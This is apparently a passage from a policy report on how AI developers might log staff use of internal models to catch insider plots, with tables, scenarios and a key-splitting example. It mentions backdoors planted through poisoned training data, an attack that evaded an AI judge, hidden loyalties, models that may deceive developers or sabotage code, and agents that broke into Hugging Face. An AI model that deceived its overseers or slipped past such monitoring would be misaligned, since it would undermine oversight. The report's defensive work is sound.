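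Twelve cases in a decade could mean that abuse was rare or that audits missed most of it. The NSA did have trouble auditing people who understood its systems. Officials said it had difficulty working out what Snowden, a contractor and system administrator, had taken because he had bypassed or deleted electronic logs.

The FBI broke the rules on a much larger scale. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and this also captures messages from Americans in contact with them. FBI staff may search this data for an American only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Officials from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence review searches and report violations to a special court.

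That court described about 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021, in an April 2022 opinion that the government published a year later. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that improper searches over the years concerned the January 2021 Capitol riot, the 2020 racial justice protests, and state and federal politicians. Staff also ran a batch search on 19,000 political donors, according to EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*.

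In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its search tools so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which some systems had previously included by default. Staff also had to write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American, and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. More than half of the 3 million came from one hacking investigation. The audits had revealed the problem, but these changes probably reduced it more than the threat of another audit would have. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, estimates that staff still made about 4,000 improper searches after the new rules, according to EIN Presswire. One was for a judge who had contacted the FBI to report civil-rights violations by local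 police.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has since said that more than 99 per cent of searches comply with the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that this figure leaves out searches the agencies never logged. Staff had used filters to narrow broad searches to particular people, including Americans. The agencies didn't count this as a new search, so the audits and annual statistics left it out. *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* reports that the court objected in March 2026 but approved another year of surveillance, and that the government still hadn't published the ruling seven months later.

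Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but court approval lets collection continue until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House of Representatives passed a renewal in April that would require a monthly outside review of every FBI search for an American. FBI lawyers rather than supervisors would have to approve those searches, and knowingly breaking the rules would be a crime. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking up the bill. In mid-November it was still unclear whether Congress would add a renewal to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Privacy groups want every search for an American to require a court warrant, which would move the outside review from after the search to before it.

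Ordinary police databases have similar problems. A 2016 Associated Press investigation found that American police staff lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended more than 325 times between 2013 and 2015 for misusing databases, often to look up partners, neighbours or journalists. An AI developer could borrow a rule from a 2016 EU directive. It requires police to log who consulted personal data, when and why. Police may use the logs only to check that the consultation was lawful, to monitor themselves, to keep the data secure, and in criminal proceedings.

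### Comparing the four

| Field | What the record covers | Who reads it | Limits on other uses | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Cockpit sound; data from routine flights | Accident investigators; analysts and a gatekeeper | Strong: safety only, with exceptions for serious misconduct | Recordings lost; disputes over punishment |
| Finance | Calls and messages about trades | Compliance staff, regulators and clients | Weak: discipline is an accepted use | Business moved to private phones |
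| Health care | Which files staff opened | Privacy officers | Weak: discipline is an intended use | Logs that nobody reads promptly |
| Intelligence and policing | Database searches | Internal auditors; for the FBI, other officials and a court | Strict for EU police logs; elsewhere the rules mainly restrict the searches | Mass rule-breaking; searches missing from the log |

Flight-data programmes suggest that people accept recording more readily when it covers a defined activity, someone outside the line of management reads the records, and a written rule bars other uses. The programmes meet all three conditions, and pilots' unions support them. Finance has a defined activity and outside regulators but only a weak bar on other uses, and its staff evaded recording on a huge scale. This fits the pattern only loosely, because many bankers may have switched to WhatsApp for convenience, whatever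 the rules were.

Hospitals fit this pattern less well. The people who read their logs usually work for the hospital and can start disciplinary action, yet staff have not abandoned the official records as bankers abandoned official phones. One reason is that staff can't treat patients without the records. Another may be that the logs reveal little about the employee. A log shows that a nurse opened a file at three in the morning, but not what she thought about it. How much a record reveals about staff may therefore matter as much as who reads it.

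The FBI failed in a different way. Its searches had outside auditors and written rules, but staff still broke the rules hundreds of thousands of times. Those safeguards may make recording fairer, but they don't ensure that it works. The audits came after the searches, individual agents faced few consequences, and the software made improper searches easy. The people who ran the system had also decided what counted as a search, a weakness that the filters exposed. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it logged prompts but not the actions of agents that staff left running overnight.

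The comparison is also biased towards aviation, where pilots had to be persuaded to take part because they could refuse. Bankers and nurses could not refuse, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept being recorded.

### Where AI research differs

Pilots give up some privacy to flight-data programmes, and in return they aren't punished for landing badly. AI developers would find this arrangement hard to copy because the programmes are used mainly to find honest mistakes. The FAA's promise excludes criminal and deliberate acts, which are what a developer needs to find if it keeps logs to prevent a power grab. The developer can't offer researchers immunity for those acts, but it can offer immunity for everything else the logs might reveal, such as a foolish question, a slow month or a plan to leave, and this would cover nearly everything most staff fear.

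Usage logs may also record unfinished thoughts, such as an idea that a researcher typed into a prompt and dropped a minute later, whereas a trader's order and a nurse's click are completed acts. The nearest equivalent is conversation in the cockpit, which European law protects much more strictly than readings from the aircraft. A developer that read all its researchers' prompts would be treating the equivalent of cockpit audio like routine flight data. But it couldn't require researchers' consent, as the rule for cockpit audio does, because anyone who was plotting something would refuse.

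Reviewers of AI logs have less to compare them with than hospitals do. A hospital can check whether a nurse who opened a patient's record was listed on the patient's care team. Exploratory research has no such list, and the best substitute, a file on each person's projects, is often out of date.

Probably the greatest difference is that an AI developer's leaders control the system that records them. Pilots can't redesign the flight recorder or choose which union colleague acts as gatekeeper. When senior bankers avoided recording, outside regulators fined their firms. An AI developer's leaders may already choose the reviewers, and they could also change what the log counts as a session or retrain the model that reads it. No outside agency has the power to inspect these logs routinely, as financial regulators inspect a bank's. A chief executive could order administrators to cover his or her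 tracks, as Snowden could cover his own with administrator access.

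## Whose use should be logged, in what detail and for how long?

Airlines can tell pilots exactly what flight data is for, and an AI developer that wants researchers to accept a usage log needs to be just as specific. A precise purpose also settles most arguments about what to log, because it shows which records the company doesn't need. A reasonable scheme would keep metadata on everyone's use, but content only for a few dangerous uses. Its main weakness is that someone might plot something harmful without any of those uses appearing in the log.

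### A purpose that someone can test

A list of specific acts is safer under European law than a vague aim such as "security". If the company words it carefully, the list also lets an outsider decide whether a particular record or search belongs in the scheme:

> The company logs AI use to find out whether anyone, including the chief executive, has done any of the following without approval: used a helpful-only model; changed a model's training or its rules of conduct; used more than 100,000 chip-hours in a month on work outside a listed project; or tried to avoid or alter this log.

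The invented threshold equals about 140 chips running non-stop for a month. The company can test each type of record in its log by asking which of the four acts that record would help reveal. The time an engineer asked about a bug, for example, reveals none of them. The company can also stage the acts. Forethought recommends that a designated team try, in realistic conditions, to reach helpful-only models without permission and to insert secret loyalties. If the team diverts computing power and the log doesn't show it, the log isn't serving its purpose. If a type of record never helps in any of these drills, the company should stop collecting it.

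Some developers could also reduce how much they need to monitor. The Forethought researchers suggest that a company might train a helpful-only model for a particular evaluation, and perhaps delete it afterwards, instead of keeping a general one. The company would then have no helpful-only sessions to log between evaluations.

Unapproved changes to a model's rules have already happened. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, Fortune (2025) reports. That May, Grok gave users controversial theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change and circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's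 *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, Newsday reports.

There is no evidence that either change was part of a power grab, and the employee who made the February change reportedly thought it would help. Users noticed both changes because the instructions were public or the answers were strange. They would be much less likely to notice a well-hidden loyalty in a model. To trace such changes, a company needs a record of who edited the instructions and who approved the edit. That record reveals far less about staff than their conversations with models do.

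Changes to training data are harder to judge after the fact. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase, in models of very different sizes. It also describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A reviewer may therefore find nothing wrong with suspicious training data, so the developer also needs to know who added the data and, ideally, which session with a model produced it.

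### Person, rank or capability

A company could log AI use only by the staff it distrusts. Most employees would then not be monitored, but someone would have to decide whom to distrust, and a manager might choose critics, people with foreign relatives or someone who had just resigned. The company would also miss any plotter who had given no cause for suspicion.

Choosing whose use to log by rank is fairer but misses too much. Logging only junior staff would exempt the people with the most power, and Banerjee and Aarne, like the Forethought researchers, think executives deserve particular scrutiny. But logging only executives would leave out junior researchers, who, Banerjee and Aarne point out, may work directly on training data and model weights and whose work attracts less attention. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model, and *Trojans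 in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites the incident as a sign that even junior insiders could do serious damage to AI models.

Scoping by capability means choosing which sessions to log based on what the user can do in them. The company logs the content of any session with a helpful-only model, whether the user is an intern or the chief executive, and stops when they go back to an ordinary model. It doesn't log the content of a recruiter's sessions writing job adverts with the company's chatbot. This approach covers executives without a special rule for them, which is useful because works councils generally can't insist on one.

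Executives seldom do technical work themselves, so the log must also record who authorised the work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that when a company puts a model into use, it should record who approved its use, what tests the model went through and how the model is meant to behave. If a similar rule covered training data, an engineer who added 2,000 examples on an executive's orders would have to enter the executive's name or take sole responsibility. Some engineers would enter a false name or none, but software can easily find a missing approval.

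Outsiders could check that the log covers everyone it should by comparing it with the number of people who have access. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people can use internal models, fine-tune them or access their weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would also have developers report how senior those people are. If 104 people can use a helpful-only model but the log covers only 100 accounts, somebody should ask why the other four are missing.

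Keeping the class narrow is hard. Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the task rather than the model, and include AI research, model evaluation and generating training data. At an AI developer, half the staff could be doing such tasks, so a content log of every session on them would hardly be narrower than a log of everyone. A better boundary is the moment when work can affect a model that other people will use. A researcher could then generate examples and train small experimental models without the company logging the content of those sessions. The company would start recording when the researcher, or an agent working for them, tried to add those examples to the training data for the next major model.

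### What each level keeps

The scheme could have the following levels. The retention periods are examples, though keeping content for six months falls within the range that French regulators recommend for ordinary access logs.

| Use | What the log keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by anyone | Metadata | 90 days, then only monthly computing power per project |
| Helpful-only sessions, and sessions that change a major model's training or rules | Metadata and content | 6 months |
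| The changes themselves | What changed, who made the change and who approved it | As long as the model or its successors are in use |
| Sessions with an unresolved flag | Metadata and content | Until the inquiry ends |
| Protected channel | Nothing | Not applicable |

Logging metadata on all staff is a compromise, because managers elsewhere have used such records to rank employees. Replacing individual entries with project totals after 90 days would prevent a director from looking up who had barely used the models several months earlier, while still letting a reviewer see a secret training run that lasted all year.

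High-risk sessions need more than a chat transcript, because an agent may carry out hundreds of steps after a single request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the original instruction, the permissions the agent held at the time, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and whether a rule or a person approved each step as parts of a useful record. If one agent passes work to another, the record should also show the handoff. Otherwise a plotter could hide the sensitive part of a task by having an approved agent pass it to a second one. The paper suggests blanking out sensitive fields in the inputs, and warns that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers.

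### A channel without a log

Staff should have a channel that keeps no record at all when they ask about legal advice, illness, union business or how to report wrongdoing. The company has no good reason to know that they asked. Even metadata would reveal too much, because a hostile manager who saw that an employee had opened the whistleblowing assistant would hardly need the text. One channel should serve all four subjects, so that anyone who learns that an employee used it can infer little about why.

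Staff may not believe their employer's promise that it isn't recording them. A developer could instead pay an outside provider for accounts whose records the developer cannot obtain. It would then be in a similar position to the Hamburg employer whose staff used their own ChatGPT accounts. Buying a competitor's chatbot would be awkward for an AI company, but worth it to give staff a channel they trust.

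A plotter could abuse the channel too. The executive in the earlier scenario might label everything "legal advice" and use it to ask how auditors look for hidden objectives, or to write the training examples. The company can't have software check whether each conversation is really about health or law, because then it would be reading them. It can limit what the channel is able to do:

- It offers only an ordinary model, never a helpful-only one.
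- It has no connection to the company's code, training data or computing clusters.
- It caps the amount of text per day, at a level that suits a long complaint but not thousands of training examples.
- Anything a person copies from it into a major model's training data enters the log at that point, like any other change.

With these limits, the channel gives a plotter little that a chatbot on a personal phone wouldn't. Closing it would barely hinder the executive, but it would expose employees who relied on the company's own tools.

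The channel also gives whistleblowers only limited protection, because it covers drafting a complaint but not searching for evidence. An employee who opens a helpful-only model to check whether it favours the chief executive will appear in the content log, however carefully she writes the complaint afterwards.

### False alarms in a broad and a narrow log

Logging fewer sessions intrudes less on staff and may also make plotters easier to find. In an example with invented figures, a developer with 2,000 employees is choosing between logging the content of all their sessions and logging only high-risk ones, which involve 100 people. In both cases, software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent sessions and has an 80 per cent chance of catching the one real case that occurs each month.

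| | All sessions | High-risk sessions only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 100 |
| Sessions per person per day | 100 | 20 |
| Sessions in a month of 20 working days | 4,000,000 | 40,000 |
| False flags | 4,000 | 40 |
| Real flags, on average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 50 |

Under the broad log, the average employee would trigger two false flags a month. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each flag, the company would need about a dozen full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time clearing innocent colleagues. Reviewing the narrow log's flags would take one person about 20 hours a month.

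Computer-security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that produced a million activity records a day, 20 of them from intruders. If software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. Reducing false alarms made much more difference than catching more intruders. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to check each one, and a reviewer who has dismissed 4,999 flags may well do the same.

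The company could instead make the software flag fewer cases, but it would then miss more real ones. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician who chaired a US committee on the use of lie detectors to screen government staff, gave the example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) of an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight spies would also fail about 1,600 people, nearly all innocent. If the agency adjusted the test so that only about 40 innocent people failed, it would miss eight of the ten spies. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), points out that an agency using the sensitive test might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or pay for long investigations to find the few real threats.

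Narrowing the log avoids that trade-off only if the real case falls inside the narrow class. If there is only an even chance that it does, the company's chance of catching it falls from 80 to 40 per cent, and about 1 flag in 100 is real. The narrow log is still easier to review, but the company would miss most plots.

One real case a month is also far too pessimistic for most companies. With one real case every ten years, about 1 flag in 6,000 would be real in the narrow log, and about 1 in 600,000 in the broad one. Whatever scope a company chooses, its reviewers should assume that the person behind a flag is almost certainly innocent. The error rates in this example are guesses, so the company should also measure those of its own software. Delaney and colleagues already ask developers to report how often their AI monitors catch known bad behaviour by models and how often they raise false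 alarms.

### The case for logging everything

Supporters of broad logging can say that the condition won't hold. A careful executive might use ordinary models for most of the plot, asking one in March about gaps in data review and another in April about auditing methods, and writing training examples a few dozen at a time as if for a marketing project. The narrow log would include none of these sessions. The reviewer would see only the last step, when the executive added the examples to the training data, and might find nothing wrong with them. If the log held the content of every session, the reviewer could look back and see the plan.

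Publishing the boundary also lets people stay just under it. If the threshold is 100,000 chip-hours a month, a plotter can use 95,000, or spread the work across three colleagues' accounts. The company can make this harder by adding up use over a year and across related projects, but any rule precise enough to reassure staff will help some people evade it. The boundary will also become outdated, because an ordinary model released next year may be more useful to a plotter than today's helpful-only model, even if it refuses some requests. The company should therefore review the scope of logging whenever it starts using a much more capable model internally.

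However, even broad logging can't cover everything, because staff can take their questions to personal accounts, where, as SecurityWeek notes, the company has no log and no oversight. Logging everything would probably push more staff, including plotters, to use those accounts. But a plotter who wants to alter the company's model still has to do it on the company's systems, where the narrow log would record the change.

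Another argument for broad logging is that AI systems might deceive their developers or sabotage security code in anyone's session. Mainly for this reason, *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that companies should at least log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. This is a good reason to monitor agents across the company, but such monitoring rarely requires identifying the user. Software could check an agent's actions under a random session code and delete the text if nothing looked wrong. The company would need the user's name only if an agent did something dangerous and the company had to find out whether someone had told the agent to do it.

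### Keeping everything briefly

A developer that finds both sides persuasive could record all content but overwrite it after 14 days, much as a cockpit voice recorder does. If someone took an action on the list, such as changing training data without approval, the system would save that person's sessions from the previous two weeks. In the earlier scenario, where the plot took six weeks, the company would recover about a third of the executive's ordinary sessions if the trigger came on the last day. If it came in the first week, the company would recover the preparations and could save what followed.

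ITPro's *Could years of AI conversations be your biggest security blind spot?* warns that stored prompts can build up into a detailed profile of a person's thoughts and habits. Short retention helps prevent this serious harm, because two weeks of prompts reveal much less than three years of them. But it doesn't protect employees from someone who searches the prompts before they are deleted. In the invented company, the buffer would hold two million sessions at any moment, and a leader who could search them might find everyone who worked on an open letter that week. European regulators would also ask why the company had to record the other 1,999 people to save one person's sessions. A company should keep such a buffer only if its own managers cannot search it, and most companies would do better without one.

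The company should keep flagged sessions longer than the normal six months, since an inquiry may outlast that period. Once a reviewer clears a session, it should return to the normal schedule, and the company should delete the flag when it deletes the session. If the company kept every flagged session for years, the safety researchers whose work sets off most alarms would have the longest records, and each new reviewer would see a history of suspicion.

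Deletion conflicts with the aim of stopping executives from erasing evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so removing or editing an entry breaks the chain. If the company followed this literally, it could never delete anything. It can instead keep the text elsewhere in encrypted form, put only fingerprints in the chain, and destroy the key to the text when the six months are up. The chain still shows that a session took place and that the text expired on schedule, so others could detect if an executive destroyed a key early.

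### A register of sensitive research

Reviewers don't have to act on each flag as it arrives. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them. Under one simple version, reviewers would open an inquiry only when the same person set off a second flag within a month. If false flags fell at random, about 6 of the 100 people in the narrow log would get at least two in a month, compared with nearly 1,200 of the 2,000 in the broad log. Waiting would be foolish after something like an attempt to switch off the log, because one such act may be enough to justify an inquiry.

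But a rule based on repeated flags would single out safety researchers, who set off far more than their share of false flags. Someone testing what a helpful-only model will do might set off two in one morning.

The company can avoid this by keeping a register of approved sensitive research. Each entry would list the project, its members, the models they use, the kind of prompts to expect and an end date. The software would check flags against the register before anyone saw them. If 32 of the 40 false flags in the narrow log came from registered projects, and the plotter wasn't on the register, reviewers would have 8 false flags left to clear and about 1 in 11 of the remaining flags would be real.

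An executive who wanted to train a hidden loyalty into a commercial model could register a study of hidden loyalties, approve it personally and use the approval to hide the real work. Each study should therefore need approval from two people on different teams, neither of whom reports to the applicant, and reviewers should still read a few registered sessions at random. The most useful safeguard is to tie each entry in the register to particular copies of a model. A team with approval to build a disloyal model could then do anything it liked to its own experimental copy, but the approval would not cover using the study's data in the next commercial model. Reviewers could check where the data went without having to guess at anyone's intentions.

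The register could deter research if joining it took weeks. A researcher won't fill in a form to test a hunch they may drop within days. The company could give each safety team a standing entry for exploratory work and let people add details within a week of starting. Some work would be flagged before its details were added, but a reviewer could settle most of these flags by waiting a few days to see whether an entry appeared.

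## Who should be able to open the logs, and for what?

In the invented company of 2,000 people, checking flags against a register of approved research would leave about eight false flags a month for a person to examine. Whoever examines them will read colleagues' prompts and sometimes learn their names. A sensible scheme would let one office read the sessions with codes in place of names, and two independent people would have to agree before anyone could match a code to a name. Staff would still need firm rules against using the log for other purposes, and a way to find out when someone has broken them.

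### One flag from alert to outcome

Suppose someone logged as user 2093 asks a helpful-only model for 300 examples that praise one government minister, then adds them to the training data for the company's next commercial model. No entry in the register matches this activity, so the software flags it.

The software's description of the session may be wrong. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a second organisation investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the output of these agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A reviewer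 should therefore read the passages that set off the flag, not just a summary. Someone could also tamper with the flagging rules, perhaps to flag the word "regulator" or exempt an executive's account, so every change to the rules should need a second person's approval.

The reviewer sees the flagged passages and the user's broad role, but not the name. The system could deliver the reviewer's question to user 2093 without revealing who that is, much as a gatekeeper calls a flight crew on an analyst's behalf. This is better than asking the head of model training whether anyone is working on political bias, because that could start a rumour about a small team, and the head of training might be the plotter. Most innocent people could answer by pointing to a project that the reviewer can check. But the question would also warn a plotter, so the reviewer should skip it if someone has tampered with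 the log or could still destroy important evidence.

User 2093 replies that the examples are for the data team, but the data team has no such project. The reviewer then writes down why the company needs to know who the user is. "Suspicious use of a helpful-only model" would fit every flag and give an approver nothing to question. A useful reason includes the suspected act from the company's published list, the facts that point to it and the innocent explanations the reviewer has checked. In this case, the reviewer could write that 300 examples favouring one politician entered the training data without a second person's approval. The reviewer should file the reason before learning the name, in storage that nobody can edit, because it is easy to invent a good reason afterwards.

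Approvers have a strong incentive to agree to every request. If they refuse one and a plot succeeds, people will blame them, whereas approving it has no consequences for them and only reduces the privacy of someone they don't know. The company could test approvers by occasionally slipping in requests with inadequate reasons and counting how many they refuse.

The name belongs to a junior researcher. Before her manager learns anything, she should hear the allegation and see the sessions, with a colleague present if she wants. Bogdan Bărbulescu's employer, by contrast, asked him to explain himself before showing him the messages it had recorded. The company usually doesn't need to suspend her in the meantime, because it can keep the 300 examples out of training until it knows more. She explains that her team had agreed to test whether a filter catches political bias and that she had put the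 examples in the wrong folder, and two colleagues confirm this.

The reviewer closes the case, removes the link between the employee's name and her code, and tells her what the reviewers read. The flag is then deleted along with the session. If the reviewers noticed that she was also looking for another job, they must not tell anyone. The remaining danger is gossip, which deleting records can't prevent, so as few people as possible should know about the inquiry.

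If user 2093 had been the executive from the earlier scenario, the reviewer would need a way to report the case that the executive couldn't block. The case should go to a board committee and an outside body at the same time, so that neither could suppress it unnoticed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body when other mechanisms have failed, and a log reviewer could have the same right.

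If two of the eight flags each month led to unmasking, the company would unmask people 240 times in ten years. Perhaps one of those cases would involve actual wrongdoing, so the company should design the procedure mainly for people who have done nothing wrong.

### Ways to hide who wrote a prompt

Commercial software already offers pseudonymisation. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, which flags possible data theft and breaches of company policy by staff, shows reviewers a code such as "AnonIS8-988" in place of a name. Microsoft turns this on by default and lets customers give administrators, analysts and investigators different permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator who switches pseudonymisation off reveals the names in past cases as well as current ones, and alerts exported to other systems carry real names. The setting protects staff from a curious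 analyst, but a chief executive can still order the administrator to switch it off.

Forethought recommends that AI developers make their information security robust against senior executives. For a usage log, that means no single person, whatever their rank, should be able to find out whose name is behind an entry. A company can encrypt the list that links codes to names and split the key among three people, so that any two can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this way of splitting a key in 1979.

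Suppose the key is the number 5. The company picks a second number at random, in this case 3, and uses the two to define the line 5 + 3x. It calculates modulo 17, which means dividing each result by 17 and keeping only the remainder. It then gives each holder one point on the line:

| Holder | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 + 3 × 1 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 5 + 3 × 2 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 5 + 3 × 3 | 14 |

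Two points determine a line. If A and B combine their points, they see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they go back one step from 8 to get the key, 5. A and C find a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same key.

One holder alone learns nothing about the key. A knows only that the key plus the random number leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. The two numbers could be 6 and 2, or they could be 10 and 15, since 25 also leaves a remainder of 8. Every key from 0 to 16 is equally possible. If A held the plain sum instead of the remainder, A could rule out any key above 8, as long as the random number wasn't negative. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could try every possibility.

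If unmasking someone requires two of the three holders, a single dishonest holder can't do it alone or stop the other two from doing it. This matters because one of the holders might be user 2093. If all three had to agree, that person could avoid being identified by refusing.

Splitting the key doesn't prevent two holders from colluding. It also fails if the person who created the key kept a copy, or if an administrator can find the same names in the login records. If one key covers the whole list, the first approved request exposes everyone to whoever handles it. The company should use a separate key for each user and replace it after unmasking that user.

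None of this stops a reviewer from recognising a colleague by style or topic. Only 100 people appear in the narrow log. If twelve of them study hidden objectives, three of those twelve work in Dublin and one of the three always writes "whilst", the code does little to hide that person's identity. Software could paraphrase the prompts first, but that would not disguise the topic, and it might remove the detail that shows whether a request was innocent. Someone determined to identify an author could also give an AI model the prompt and samples of everyone's messages and ask for the most likely match. The company should choose reviewers who don't work with the people in the log, forbid them to try to identify authors and have them pass on any case where they recognise the author.

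Managers often want to know only what staff in general use AI for, and they can learn this without opening anyone's sessions. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool for such questions. Clio uses an AI model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. It discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic first applied Clio to a million customer conversations, and later used it to analyse about 200,000 internal transcripts from its coding tool for the study of its own engineers.

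A director could learn from summaries like these that a third of sessions involve debugging, which removes one excuse for reading the log. The summaries are poorly suited to finding someone plotting alone, because the tool discards groups of one. They can also identify people indirectly. If the topic "complaints to regulators" disappears in the month after someone resigns, colleagues can guess who was asking about it.

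Clio's safeguards also lacked a mathematical guarantee of privacy. In 2025 Google researchers proposed an alternative, Urania, based on differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can change the results. This works better for large groups than small ones, because the noise needed to hide one person in a small group may also hide the overall patterns. A developer with 100 people in its log might get summaries too vague to be useful.

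### Five possible readers

| Reader | Answers to | What it could misuse | Could it act against the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | Head of security, and ultimately the chief executive | Searches for leakers and critics | Hardly |
| Separate internal office | The board, if the board controls its budget and appointments | Personal details that it learns from many cases | It can report, but not remove |
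| Board committee | The board, and whoever appoints the board | Evidence against rivals in a boardroom dispute | Yes, unless the chief executive controls the board |
| Staff-elected gatekeeper | The staff | Names of suspects; protection for friends | It can refuse requests and raise the alarm |
| Outside assessors | Their own organisation, under a contract with the company | Trade secrets and staff confidences | They can publish or go to a regulator, but the company may end their access |

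Giving the job to the security team costs the least, and the team knows the systems best. It needs quick access to metadata because a thief with a stolen password may copy files within minutes. But the same team investigates leaks, and if it can also read prompts, only its own restraint keeps it from searching them for leakers. It should run the logging software without routine access to content.

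A separate office could read the flagged sessions. Its independence depends on who can cut its budget or dismiss its head. If the chief executive can do either, the office will probably investigate junior researchers more vigorously than executives. It helps to give those decisions to a board committee and to appoint the head for a fixed term of, say, four years.

Board committees have authority that the other readers lack, but directors can't review flags every week. Charnock and colleagues name two existing bodies that could hear serious concerns: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the company's directors. A founder who holds most of a company's votes could dismiss a similar committee along with the directors who created it.

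Formal authority may not be enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 without giving the public a detailed reason. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A committee acting on a usage log would at least have specific evidence to show employees and investors.

An elected gatekeeper protects staff well against searches made without a specific suspicion, because they are the only one on the list who loses their position for approving careless requests. But a popular executive might have friends among the voters, and a gatekeeper might warn a colleague under suspicion. The gatekeeper also can't dismiss anyone, so the role is better suited to holding part of a key than to running investigations.

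Outside assessors are the least likely to care about office politics, but they depend on the company for access and sometimes for money. An assessor who expects a contract renewal may find it hard to accuse the person who signs it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

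The best combination is probably for the separate office to read coded sessions, while a member of the board committee, the elected gatekeeper and an outside body each hold a share of the key. If the chief executive influences the committee, the gatekeeper and the outside body can still unmask an executive, and the chief executive would have to win over a second holder to unmask a critic. That may not be very difficult if the company chooses and pays the outside body, so the staff or a regulator should be able to veto the appointment.

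### What embedded assessors may see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began hosting outside assessors in 2026. The assessors mainly study the behaviour of AI models and the safeguards around them rather than staff misconduct, but the systems they work with may contain what staff have typed.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic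 encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. The team is bound by confidentiality agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

These limits protect customers and trade secrets. Neither CNA nor Clubic mentions a rule about employees' prompts, their personnel records or what happens if an assessor comes across a private conversation. The wall between the METR team and its colleagues would reduce the spread of anything the team saw, but it doesn't cover whether the team may pass it to an employee's manager. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

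OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The promised access includes "monitoring systems" and discussions with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that Apollo will draw on evidence from that use and on flagged behaviours. This evidence could include employees' prompts, because OpenAI's software for monitoring coding agents reads every message staff send to the agents. It is unclear whether OpenAI removes employees' names before sharing the evidence.

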